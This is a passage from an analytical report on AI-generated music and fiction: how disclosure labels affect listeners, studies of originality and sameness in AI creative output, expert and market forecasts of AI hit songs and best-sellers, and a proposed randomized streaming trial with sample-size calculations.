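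A loss of listeners could still have several causes. Fans may resent the deception, or they may still like the song just as much but stop listening to support human musicians. News of the exposure will also bring in curious listeners, who lower the average save rate. Even basic streaming figures for "Rubberz" are missing for the weeks before and after the admission.

A streaming service could separate some of these causes with an experiment. It could randomly divide new listeners into three groups, telling the first at the start that a song is AI-made, the second a week later, and the third only when the experiment ends. The difference in uptake between the first and third groups would measure how much the song's uptake depended on listeners believing a human made it, though some of the difference could come from listeners boycotting AI music. Any further loss in the second group would probably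 be a reaction to having been misled.

### What attitude surveys add

Opinion surveys suggest that disclosure should harm AI music considerably. According to Michigan Public, Luminate found that net interest in using AI to make music fell from −13 per cent in May 2025 to −20 per cent in November. Net interest is the share of people with a positive view minus the share with a negative one. About a third were indifferent, so if everyone else took a side, a score of −20 means roughly 43 per cent were against and 23 per cent in favour.

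In the survey, people viewed wholly AI-made songs more negatively than partial uses of AI, such as writing lyrics. They were especially negative about new songs in the style of an existing artist. The decline was most notable among younger listeners.

A trend like this affects how to interpret older experiments. Friedrichsen and colleagues ran theirs in 2024, and disclosure may hurt a song more now than it did then. Surveys can also give some idea of which listeners will react most strongly to a label.

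People's stated attitudes to AI music are a poor guide to what they will play. In Ipsos's survey for Deezer, 40 per cent said they would skip AI-generated songs, according to BusinessWorld, but people can skip only the ones they recognise. People who dislike AI art in general may also still like particular works. In the picture test, nearly half of those who most disliked AI art chose an AI picture as their favourite. A song can also be a very large hit if even a small part of the 23 per cent who view AI music favourably play it repeatedly.

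Luminate did not ask why people had changed their minds, but Audrey Schomer, who wrote its report, suggested that musicians' campaigns against AI, general weariness with the technology and young people's worries about jobs may have contributed. None of these reasons concerns how the songs sound, so a fall in the survey score is weak evidence that AI music has become worse or that listeners have grown bored with it.

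### Labels on streaming services

Labels on released songs would show how people behave when they know a song is AI-made, and in 2026 several streaming services began introducing them. In March Apple Music asked record labels and distributors to flag AI use when they deliver a song, and in April Spotify began testing AI Credits, which describe how an artist used AI, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*. Both systems rely on suppliers to report AI use honestly. Deezer detects fully AI-generated tracks itself and labels the albums that contain them.

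In August Spotify went further with a badge for AI Personas, its term for artist identities that AI may have generated and that represent no real person. According to Carman (2026), in *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI*, artists could declare themselves from 11 August, and the badges were due to appear in mid-September on artists' profiles, in search results and beside songs in playlists.

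Spotify also checks the profiles of artists who have not opted in for photorealistic AI-generated identities, starting with profiles whose audiences exceed a set size. Artists can appeal. Listeners can find out whether the artist opted in or Spotify applied the badge, according to Michigan Public's *Spotify will now label AI creators posing as human artists* (2026).

The badge describes the artist's public identity, not how the music was made. Fenix Flexin is a real person, so his profile would not qualify even if software generated every sound on "Rubberz". A human composer who released music as a photorealistic invented singer could receive a badge even if the music involved no AI. Researchers who want to know how listeners respond to AI-made songs would need to combine the badges with AI Credits or detection software.

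Even so, the badges provide evidence that was not available when the Velvet Sundown was exposed. They reveal the same fact about many acts at about the same time, while the songs stay the same. Researchers can compare an act's streams before and after the badge with those of similar human acts over the same weeks. Play counts will show any change, even in countries whose charts now exclude AI songs. If Spotify published its audience threshold, researchers could also compare acts just above it with acts just below, much as Aguiar and Waldfogel compared the 50th and 51st songs on Spotify's list.

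A fall in streams after a badge appears is hard to interpret, mainly because the badge also reduces exposure. Spotify leaves AI Personas out of its recommendations by default. Suppose that an act loses 40 per cent of its streams after the badge appears and similar human acts lose 10 per cent. The act has kept 60 ÷ 90, or two-thirds, of the streams it would otherwise have had. If recommendations used to supply a third of its plays, losing them would account for the whole difference, and listeners' opinions may not have changed at all. Music that Deezer labels also loses recommendations, as Water & Music's *Who’s responsible for labeling AI music?* explains.

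Spotify could largely avoid this by counting only plays started from listeners' own saved songs. Those listeners found the song before the badge appeared and do not need a recommendation to hear it again, so a sudden fall in their replays would be good evidence that the badge had changed how they felt about it. The badge has one version for personas declared by the artist and another for those identified by Spotify, according to PPC Land's *Spotify drops AI persona artists from recommendations in mid September*. A larger fall for the acts that Spotify identified would suggest that listeners were reacting to deception, although acts that declare themselves may differ in other ways.

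Badges may also affect acts that don't have one. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reviews research showing that when only some items carry a warning, people find the others more credible, even after the labelling policy is explained to them. An AI act too small for Spotify to have reviewed could therefore look more human than it did before badges. If it gained listeners as a result, comparing acts on either side of the size threshold for review would exaggerate the harm a badge does.

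## Whether popular works are original works

If listeners keep replaying a song after learning that AI made it, they evidently value it. But creativity also requires originality, and original works don't obviously sell better. A song can sell because it resembles recent hits or because it stands out from them. To find out which is more common, researchers have to measure how much a work differs from others separately from how popular it is.

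### Distance from other hits

Askin and Mauskapf (2017), in *What Makes Popular Culture Popular?*, did this for songs that appeared on the Hot 100 between August 1958 and March 2016. For about 25,000 of them they obtained data from the Echo Nest, a music-analysis company that Spotify bought in 2014. Its software describes a recording by features such as tempo, key, energy and "danceability". Askin and Mauskapf used eleven of these and put each on a scale from 0 to 1, so that every song became a list of eleven numbers. They then compared each song with every other song that had charted in the year before its debut, using cosine similarity:

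similarity of a and b = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₁₁b₁₁) ÷ (√(a₁² + … + a₁₁²) × √(b₁² + … + b₁₁²)).

The result is 1 when the two lists have the same proportions, and it falls as they diverge. Because a country song and a reggae song can have similar numbers and still sound different, Askin and Mauskapf multiplied each result by the average similarity of the two genres. If a rock song and a folk song scored 0.75 and their genres had a similarity of 0.8, the adjusted score would be 0.6. A song's typicality is the average of its adjusted scores. The mean typicality was 0.81 and the standard deviation was 0.06, so most hits were fairly similar to one another.

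Moderately typical songs had the best chance of reaching the top ten or No. 1, while the most and least typical songs were more likely to stay outside the Top 40. This pattern held after Askin and Mauskapf controlled for genre, record label and the artist's earlier hits. One of their examples is the Beatles' "Come Together", which reached No. 1 in 1969. Its typicality was 0.66, mainly because it was much less energetic and cheerful than other hits of the time.

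Since success rises with originality and then falls, a song that charts higher is not necessarily more original. A song might stall at No. 60 because it is too much like its rivals or because it is too strange, and a song that is too strange is more original than the song at No. 1. Suppose that 60 per cent of new songs are close imitations, 30 per cent are moderately different and 10 per cent are radically different, and that their chances of becoming hits are 1, 2 and 0.5 per cent respectively. Out of 10,000 songs, the hits will be 60 imitations, 60 moderately different songs and 5 radically different ones. Moderately different songs make up 48 per cent of the hits but only 30 per cent of all songs, so a hit is some evidence of moderate originality and evidence against radical originality. Almost half of the hits are imitations.

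The relationship is less certain than the example suggests, because Askin and Mauskapf studied only songs that had already charted. Those songs were slightly more typical than music in general, so familiarity may help a song get onto the chart even if some difference then helps it climb. Their eleven features also leave out the lyrics and most of the melody.

The measure compares songs only with other recent hits, whereas an original song departs from everything that already exists. A faithful imitation of a forgotten style would look unusual if no other hit used it. "Rubberz", with its 1980s synth-pop sound, might well score as different from the other hits of 2026, although its harshest critics called it a pastiche.

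### More favourites and less novelty

Measuring popularity and originality in the same works gives a more direct test. In *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, Zhou and Lee (2024) studied more than 4 million pictures by over 50,000 users of a large art-sharing website. They used tags such as "Midjourney" and posts in AI art groups to identify about 5,800 users who had started using AI image generators, and compared them with artists who had not.

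To measure novelty, the study used one AI model to describe each picture's subject in words and another to record its visual style. It turned both into lists of numbers and calculated how far each picture was from earlier ones. It measured value by favourites per view, which is close to appeal.

| Measure | What it captures | Change after adopting AI |
|---|---|---|
| Favourites per view | Share of views that led to a favourite within two weeks | Rose from 2% to 3% by the sixth month |
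| Average content novelty | Average distance of a picture's subject from earlier subjects | Fell |
| Peak content novelty | The largest such distance | Rose, though only just significantly |
| Average and peak visual novelty | The same distances for visual style | Both fell |

The average picture became less original even as it gained more favourites, so the extra favourites were not a sign of growing originality. Adopters who found more novel subjects still tended to gain more favourites, although some were penalised for more unusual visual styles. These are only correlations, and artists chose whether to adopt AI.

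Peak content novelty may have risen because adopters posted more. They added about 7 extra pictures in the month they adopted AI and 15 in the next, and the most unusual picture in a large set tends to be stranger than the most unusual in a small one. Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) tested this in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, using data on 31,076 artists up to December 2023. They placed descriptions of the pictures on a kind of map where similar subjects lie close together. The pictures with the most unusual subjects are those that would touch a rubber band stretched around all the points. Zhou and colleagues count these as H-creative, or new to history.

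The adopters produced about 2 per cent more of these pictures than other artists did, but about 2 per cent fewer after Zhou and colleagues adjusted for the total number of pictures each group made. The whole advantage therefore came from volume, and the researchers found no sign that working with AI made people better at finding new subjects.

As they acknowledge, the method ignores value and can miss valuable combinations of familiar things, such as Picasso's mix of Western and African art, because these fall inside the band. Both studies also cover early image generators, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5, and artists who were mostly hobbyists, so neither measures what current systems can do.

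### Better one by one, more alike as a group

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write eight-sentence adventure stories for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote unaided, some could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and some could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some of the writers had been offered AI ideas.

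Readers rated stories from the five-idea group 8.1 per cent higher for novelty and 9 per cent higher for usefulness, which covered whether a story suited its audience and could become a published book. The gains went mainly to writers who had scored poorly on a test of inherent creativity, while the most creative writers gained almost nothing.

Doshi and Hauser then used software to measure how similar each story was to the others in its group. Access to one AI-generated idea raised the average similarity by about 11 per cent of the range among stories written without AI, and access to five raised it by about 9 per cent. They compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but together they produce a narrower range of stories.

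GPT-4 is now an old model, but later studies have found the same pattern. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), stories passed through a chain of contributors who planned, wrote, reviewed and revised them. Readers rated the all-AI stories as more creative than the all-human ones, but the AI stories were less diverse. Starting an otherwise all-AI chain with one human planner made the stories more diverse without lowering their creativity ratings. A human who revised the AI's work also added diversity but lowered the ratings. This suggests that a person who supplies only the initial idea for a hit may deserve credit for much of what makes it different from other works.

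D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used 44 writing prompts from Reddit and stories with at least 100 upvotes each that people had written in response. The basic test was to decide which of two stories had a narrative more similar to that of a third. People judged 100 comparisons, and software that agreed with them 82 per cent of the time judged the rest.

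When the first story was by AI, a human story was a closer match than another AI story only 9 to 17 per cent of the time. Even when the first story was by a person, another person's story was the closer match only 31 per cent of the time. This would be expected if AI stories sit near the middle of the range, because points scattered around the edge of a circle are mostly closer to its centre than to one another. Telling the models what to avoid, or making their word choices more random, did little to help.

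The stories were alike across models from different companies as well as within a single model. The comparisons within a single model may be somewhat unfair, since they set one model against many human authors, and one author's stories might also resemble each other.

Some evidence suggests, however, that AI fiction can be varied. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) reports that giving the AI an individual author's biography for each text reduced the average similarity of its fiction from 0.68 to 0.58. The AI texts in that study even varied more within a genre, on average, than human ones. Newer models did not produce notably more varied texts from basic prompts, so sameness seems to depend on how people use a model as well as on the model itself.

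For music the evidence is indirect. Casini, Cros Vila and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music*, collected data on 101,953 songs that people made with Suno and Udio in 2024. The prompts clustered around genres, instruments and themes such as pets, coffee and summer, and many users had submitted identical prompts. Because they analysed the text and not the sound, their results show that people ask for similar songs but not how similar the resulting songs are.

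### Why tests of single works miss sameness

In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, readers gave higher novelty ratings to stories that were more similar to one another. Each reader saw only six of the 293 stories, too few to notice recurring ideas.

Similarity among works shows up only when someone compares them with one another. Suppose a generator makes 100 songs that all build to the same kind of chorus, and researchers pair each with a different human song and play each pair to a different listener. If every listener finds the chorus fresh and prefers the AI song, the generator wins 100 to 0. A generator whose 100 songs were all completely different would get the same score if every listener preferred them, because the test never compares a generator's songs with one another.

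Charts have the same weakness because they rank songs one at a time. If someone releases 100 nearly identical songs and one becomes a hit, the chart looks the same as if they had released only that one. The other 99 may fail because listeners are tired of the formula, but most songs fail anyway, so their absence from the chart isn't evidence of this. Reviewers who compare a few famous AI hits will also underestimate how similar AI songs are, since people have already picked those hits from a very large output.

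Copies do not make the first work of its kind any less original. But similarity among generated works lowers the chance that any particular one is the first of its kind. This similarity matters more as more people use the same few systems, because each user may like a song that thousands of others have also been given.

### Whether audiences reward novelty in the longer run

People who trust audiences can reply that audiences do reward novelty, if one looks beyond a song's peak chart position. Askin and Mauskapf found that a song one standard deviation less typical than average stayed on the Hot 100 for about 11.5 weeks, compared with 11 for an average song. They also measured how much each song sounded like the others on the chart in the same week, and found that a song one standard deviation more typical than another fell about 0.6 places further each week. No. 1 songs were usually less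 typical than other charting songs, although the gap had narrowed by the end of the period studied.

These results suggest how a market might correct for sameness. If AI filled the charts with similar songs, each would face more close rivals, and a song that sounded different would have an advantage. Musicians would then have a reason to stop using AI's standard output, which would weaken Doshi and Hauser's dilemma. This would work only if listeners heard enough of the similar songs to tire of them.

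*Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (Youngblood, Nusz and Simon, 2026) gives the counter-view limited support. The study analysed 130,882 images from daily contests on the website Artbreeder, where users start from one image and remix each other's versions. It measured novelty by how unusual an image was for the site. Other things being equal, an image one standard deviation more novel than another got about 4 per cent more likes, but users did not remix it more often. Despite this slight preference for novelty, images became less novel over the course of a contest and drifted towards the site's dominant style, especially portraits of women. The researchers could not tell whether the users or the AI models caused the drift.

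None of this evidence covers a long period. Half a week is a small gain, and the Artbreeder contests were daily. Artists like Van Gogh, the usual examples of audiences eventually rewarding originality, are a biased sample because it leaves out original artists who remained obscure.

A better test would measure how much songs differed from others when they came out, then count how often people still play them twenty years later. Researchers could compare the typicality scores of older Hot 100 songs with their current streams. For AI songs, this would also remove most of the curiosity effect, but they began to chart only in the mid-2020s, so nobody can run the test on them for many years.

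## Hit songs and bestsellers as milestones for AI

AI researchers were using hits as a measure of machine ability years before an AI song reached a chart. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents estimated when 32 tasks would become feasible for AI. These included composing a song "that is good enough to reach the US Top 40", with the system producing the complete song as an audio file, and writing fiction, long or short, "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list".

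### The forecasts

Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could manage it within a year, whether or not any lab would choose to. Each person gave three answers, such as the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of feasibility. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The average reached 50 per cent after 11.4 years for the song (2027) and after 33 years for the book (2049). Only 38 people answered the question about the song, and only 27 answered the one about the book.

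The answers also depended on how the question was phrased. According to *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), a post from the research group Rethink Priorities, people asked when AI would have an even chance of producing a Top 40 song typically answered ten years, while those asked for the chance of this happening within ten years typically answered 27.5 per cent.

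Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 296 researchers, mostly in 2019, for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). Grace's team repeated its own survey in 2022 and 2023, with the same wording for both tasks. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 participants, about 250 of whom considered each task. The news site The Decoder gives the predicted dates for the best-seller task from the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

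| Survey | Researchers | Even chance of an AI best-seller |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2049 |
| 2019 | 296 | 2034 |
| 2022 | 738 | About 2038 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | About 2030 |

The jump between 2016 and 2019 is hard to measure. When Zhang and colleagues reanalysed the 2016 answers with a different method of averaging, the predicted best-seller date moved from 2049 to 2059. They also changed many of the questions, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). The change between 2022 and 2023, after ChatGPT's release, is more certain. Among participants who named years, the typical predicted date moved about six years earlier, with a margin of error from 2.4 to 9.7 years.

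The predicted dates for the Top 40 song moved less. Zhang's participants expected it sooner than the 2016 group had. Between 2022 and 2023 the typical answer moved another 2.6 years earlier, a shift small enough to be chance. A chart in the 2025 journal version of the paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, places the song date predicted in 2023 before the best-seller date, so no later than about 2030.

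A more recent panel of experts considered a prize instead of a sales list. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) describes a "rapid" scenario for 2030 in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize. On average, the panellists estimated that 23 per cent of the panel would pick that scenario as the closest match in 2030, and the paper reports this as the scenario's probability. Since the scenario also includes new cures for cancer, the figure is a poor forecast of whether AI will write such novels.

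### Ability and event

The words "good enough" make the survey questions about ability, whereas a chart records an event. Either can occur without the other.

An excellent AI song will not chart if nobody releases it or if the chart's rules exclude it. *AI generated music. Banned from the charts, but still in your playlist* (Barnett, 2026) points out that the songs ARIA now bars are still on streaming services. A streaming service can also remove a song before any chart excludes it. "Heart on My Sleeve", a 2023 song with AI imitations of Drake and The Weeknd, had 600,000 Spotify streams before the service removed it, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a new song with AI-generated vocals be streamed over 10 million*. A famous name or a familiar tune can also bring success to a song that would otherwise have failed.

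The Rethink Priorities post assumes that if a milestone has happened, it must be feasible. That works for some of the survey's other tasks. For example, a two-legged robot that beats the fastest human runners over five kilometres can run that fast. The assumption works less well for a music chart, because the performer's fame and the label's budget also contribute to a song's position.

It is also unclear how good "good enough" is. On the loosest reading, a song qualifies if it is no worse than the worst song ever to reach the Top 40, which is a low bar. A stricter reading compares chances. Suppose a label gives 100 human songs a full campaign and 20 reach the Top 40. A generator's songs would be good enough if about 20 in 100 got there with the same campaigns. One hit cannot show this. If each AI song had only a 2 per cent chance, at least one of 100 would still succeed with probability

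1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87 per cent.

The wording also sets no limit on human help. The system must output the finished audio, but a person could write the prompt, supply the lyrics and pick the best of 500 versions. Unlike the song and book tasks, some tasks that Grace's team added in 2023, such as building a payment website, require the AI to work "without more input from humans".

### Questions that depend on a chart

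People who write questions for forecasting sites avoid the vagueness of "good enough" by tying the answer to a published chart. They then have to define what counts as an AI song, and their definitions differ widely.

The rules of Polymarket's real-money question *Will another AI-generated song reach number 1 on any Billboard chart* required AI to create most of the vocals, composition and production, but let people prompt, mix and edit. On Manifold, where people bet play money, *Will a fully AI-generated song reach Billboard Top 10 by 2027?* allows no human singing, songwriting or production. Another Manifold question, *AI-generated song in Billboard Top 100 by end of 2025?*, required AI to have generated or significantly assisted at least half of the audio content. Kalshi, another real-money site, accepted any song that was "at least partially AI-generated", according to PredictMarketCap.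 A song with human lyrics and an AI voice, like Xania Monet's, would fail Manifold's Top 10 rules but pass Kalshi's. Forecasters who agree about what AI can do could therefore give very different odds on these questions.

Hits whose AI origin is hidden cause more trouble. The Polymarket question counted only songs "widely reported" to be entirely AI-generated, and Improve the News' *Will an AI-Generated Song Chart on the Billboard Hot 100 Before 2027?* quotes the critic Aisha Harris predicting a hit "that we are aware of". If a hit's makers kept its origin secret, such questions would still resolve to "no". Evidence can also arrive after a question's deadline. "Rubberz" came out in early June 2026, but the detailed evidence against it appeared only in late July, so a question that closed on 30 June would have missed it whatever its chart position.

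These odds reflect beliefs about charts as well as about AI. In mid-May 2026, three weeks before the release of "Rubberz", Kalshi's traders put the chance of an AI song on the Hot 100 that year at 45 per cent. In August, 911 forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will an AI-created song chart in the top 20* put the chance of one doing so before 2027 at 26 per cent. The factors displayed with that question include a report that Billboard had blocked an AI song and YouTube's plan to withdraw its data, neither of which affects the quality of AI songs.

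Metaculus' *By 2050, will at least 25% of Year-End Billboard Hot 100 songs* (2022) requires AI to be the main composer of at least a quarter of the year's biggest hits, which reduces the role of luck because one unexpected success cannot decide the answer. By late 2024, 86 forecasters put the chance at 65 per cent. The answer will still depend on which songs Billboard includes and which songwriters disclose their use of AI.

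The Manifold question *When will I mistake an AI-generated song for a popular human-created song* tests only whether a listener can tell AI songs from hits, not whether AI songs chart. Each December, the question's author listens to five unfamiliar Hot 100 songs, each paired with a similar AI song, and guesses which is which. One mistake is enough to resolve the question. Someone who is right 90 per cent of the time would have a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of making at least one mistake in five pairs. The test does remove the effects of fame and promotion.

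### The Top 40 song in December 2026

No song publicly identified as AI-made is known to have reached the US Top 40 by December 2026, if that means the first 40 places on the Hot 100. The highest reported place is No. 58, for "Rubberz", which Stereogum described in a headline as the first AI-generated Hot 100 hit. AI songs have topped specialist Billboard charts and a major South Korean chart, but these don't count as the US Top 40. An AI song may have reached the Top 40 without being identified as one.

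On the loose reading, AI very probably has the ability to make a Top 40 song. If Treblo generated nearly all of "Rubberz", software has already made a recording that reached No. 58 under a moderately well-known rapper's name, and a bigger star or a larger campaign can move a song much further than the 18 places from there to No. 40. The Rethink Priorities author judged this milestone unmet in February 2023, and the 2016 group saw an even chance by 2027, so the typical forecast was about right and perhaps slightly late. On the strict reading, nobody knows whether AI has the ability, because nobody has given AI and human songs equal campaigns.

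### The milestone as a trial

A streaming service could test the strict reading directly:

1. Researchers write 140 song briefs in the genres of the current Top 40, before anyone makes a song. They take the generator's first output for each brief, with no hand-picking.
2. For each brief, a songwriter who has had a Top 40 hit makes a song to match. All the songs come out under unknown names.
3. The service plays each song to a random set of volunteers who like the genre, at a random point in a playlist and with play counts hidden.
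4. Half of the listeners see who or what made the song and half do not. All have agreed beforehand that the service may withhold this until the end.
5. For six months the service records who saves the song and who chooses to play it again.

Hiding the play counts prevents the kind of early luck that made the same songs fare differently across Music Lab's worlds. The first step puts the machine at a disadvantage, because songwriters throw away drafts too. A fairer version would let the same editor choose one of three drafts from each side. Adding a group in which a person picks the best of 50 AI outputs would show what a person and a generator can do together.

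The trial must be large enough to detect a modest difference. Suppose listeners save 10 per cent of the AI songs and 12 per cent of the human ones. Researchers usually accept a 5 per cent risk of finding a difference where none exists (the significance level) and want an 80 per cent chance of finding a real one (the power). These choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula for the listeners needed in each group:

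n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²
= 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1056) ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 3,800.

That would be enough if every listener heard a different song. If all 3,800 heard the same AI song, the trial would measure only that song. Songs differ in appeal, so the number of songs matters as well as the number of listeners. Suppose, for illustration, that save rates within each group vary from song to song with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The trial would then need:

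| Listeners per song | Songs per group | Listeners per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,800 | 3,800 |
| 20 | 285 | 5,700 |
| 100 | 136 | 13,600 |
| 1,000 | 102 | 102,000 |

The trial needs at least 98 songs on each side, however many people hear each song. Comparing one AI hit with one human hit therefore provides almost no evidence about generators. With 100 listeners per song, 140 briefs are enough. The four combinations of maker and label then need a total of 56,000 listeners, which a large service could easily provide. If the matching works well enough that half of the variation between songs comes from their briefs, 87 briefs would be enough.

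Comparing labels takes fewer songs than comparing makers, because the same songs appear with and without the label, so differences between songs cancel out. Learning whether a label hurts AI songs more than it helps human ones would still take many listeners. Even ignoring variation between songs, detecting a two-point gap between those two effects takes about twice as many listeners per group as detecting a two-point gap between two save rates.

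Replays are a better sign of lasting appeal than saves but need a bigger trial. If a third of the people who save a song are still playing it after three months, the replay rates to compare are 3.3 and 4 per cent. Detecting that difference takes about 12,500 listeners per group, before allowing for differences between songs.

A trial that finds no significant difference does not show that the AI songs are good enough, because a very small trial would probably find none even if they were worse. The researchers should decide in advance how large a shortfall they would tolerate, say two percentage points, and test whether they can rule out a larger one. If both kinds of song had a true save rate of 12 per cent, this test would need about 4,100 listeners per group, before allowing for differences between songs.

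An online bookshop could run the same trial with novels by showing random readers an opening chapter and recording who buys the book and who finishes it. The trial would be slower because each reader has to spend hours on a single book, and commissioning human novels to matching briefs would be expensive.

Such a trial would also give researchers a set of AI works that nobody had picked for being unusual. They could measure how much those works resemble one another and existing hits.
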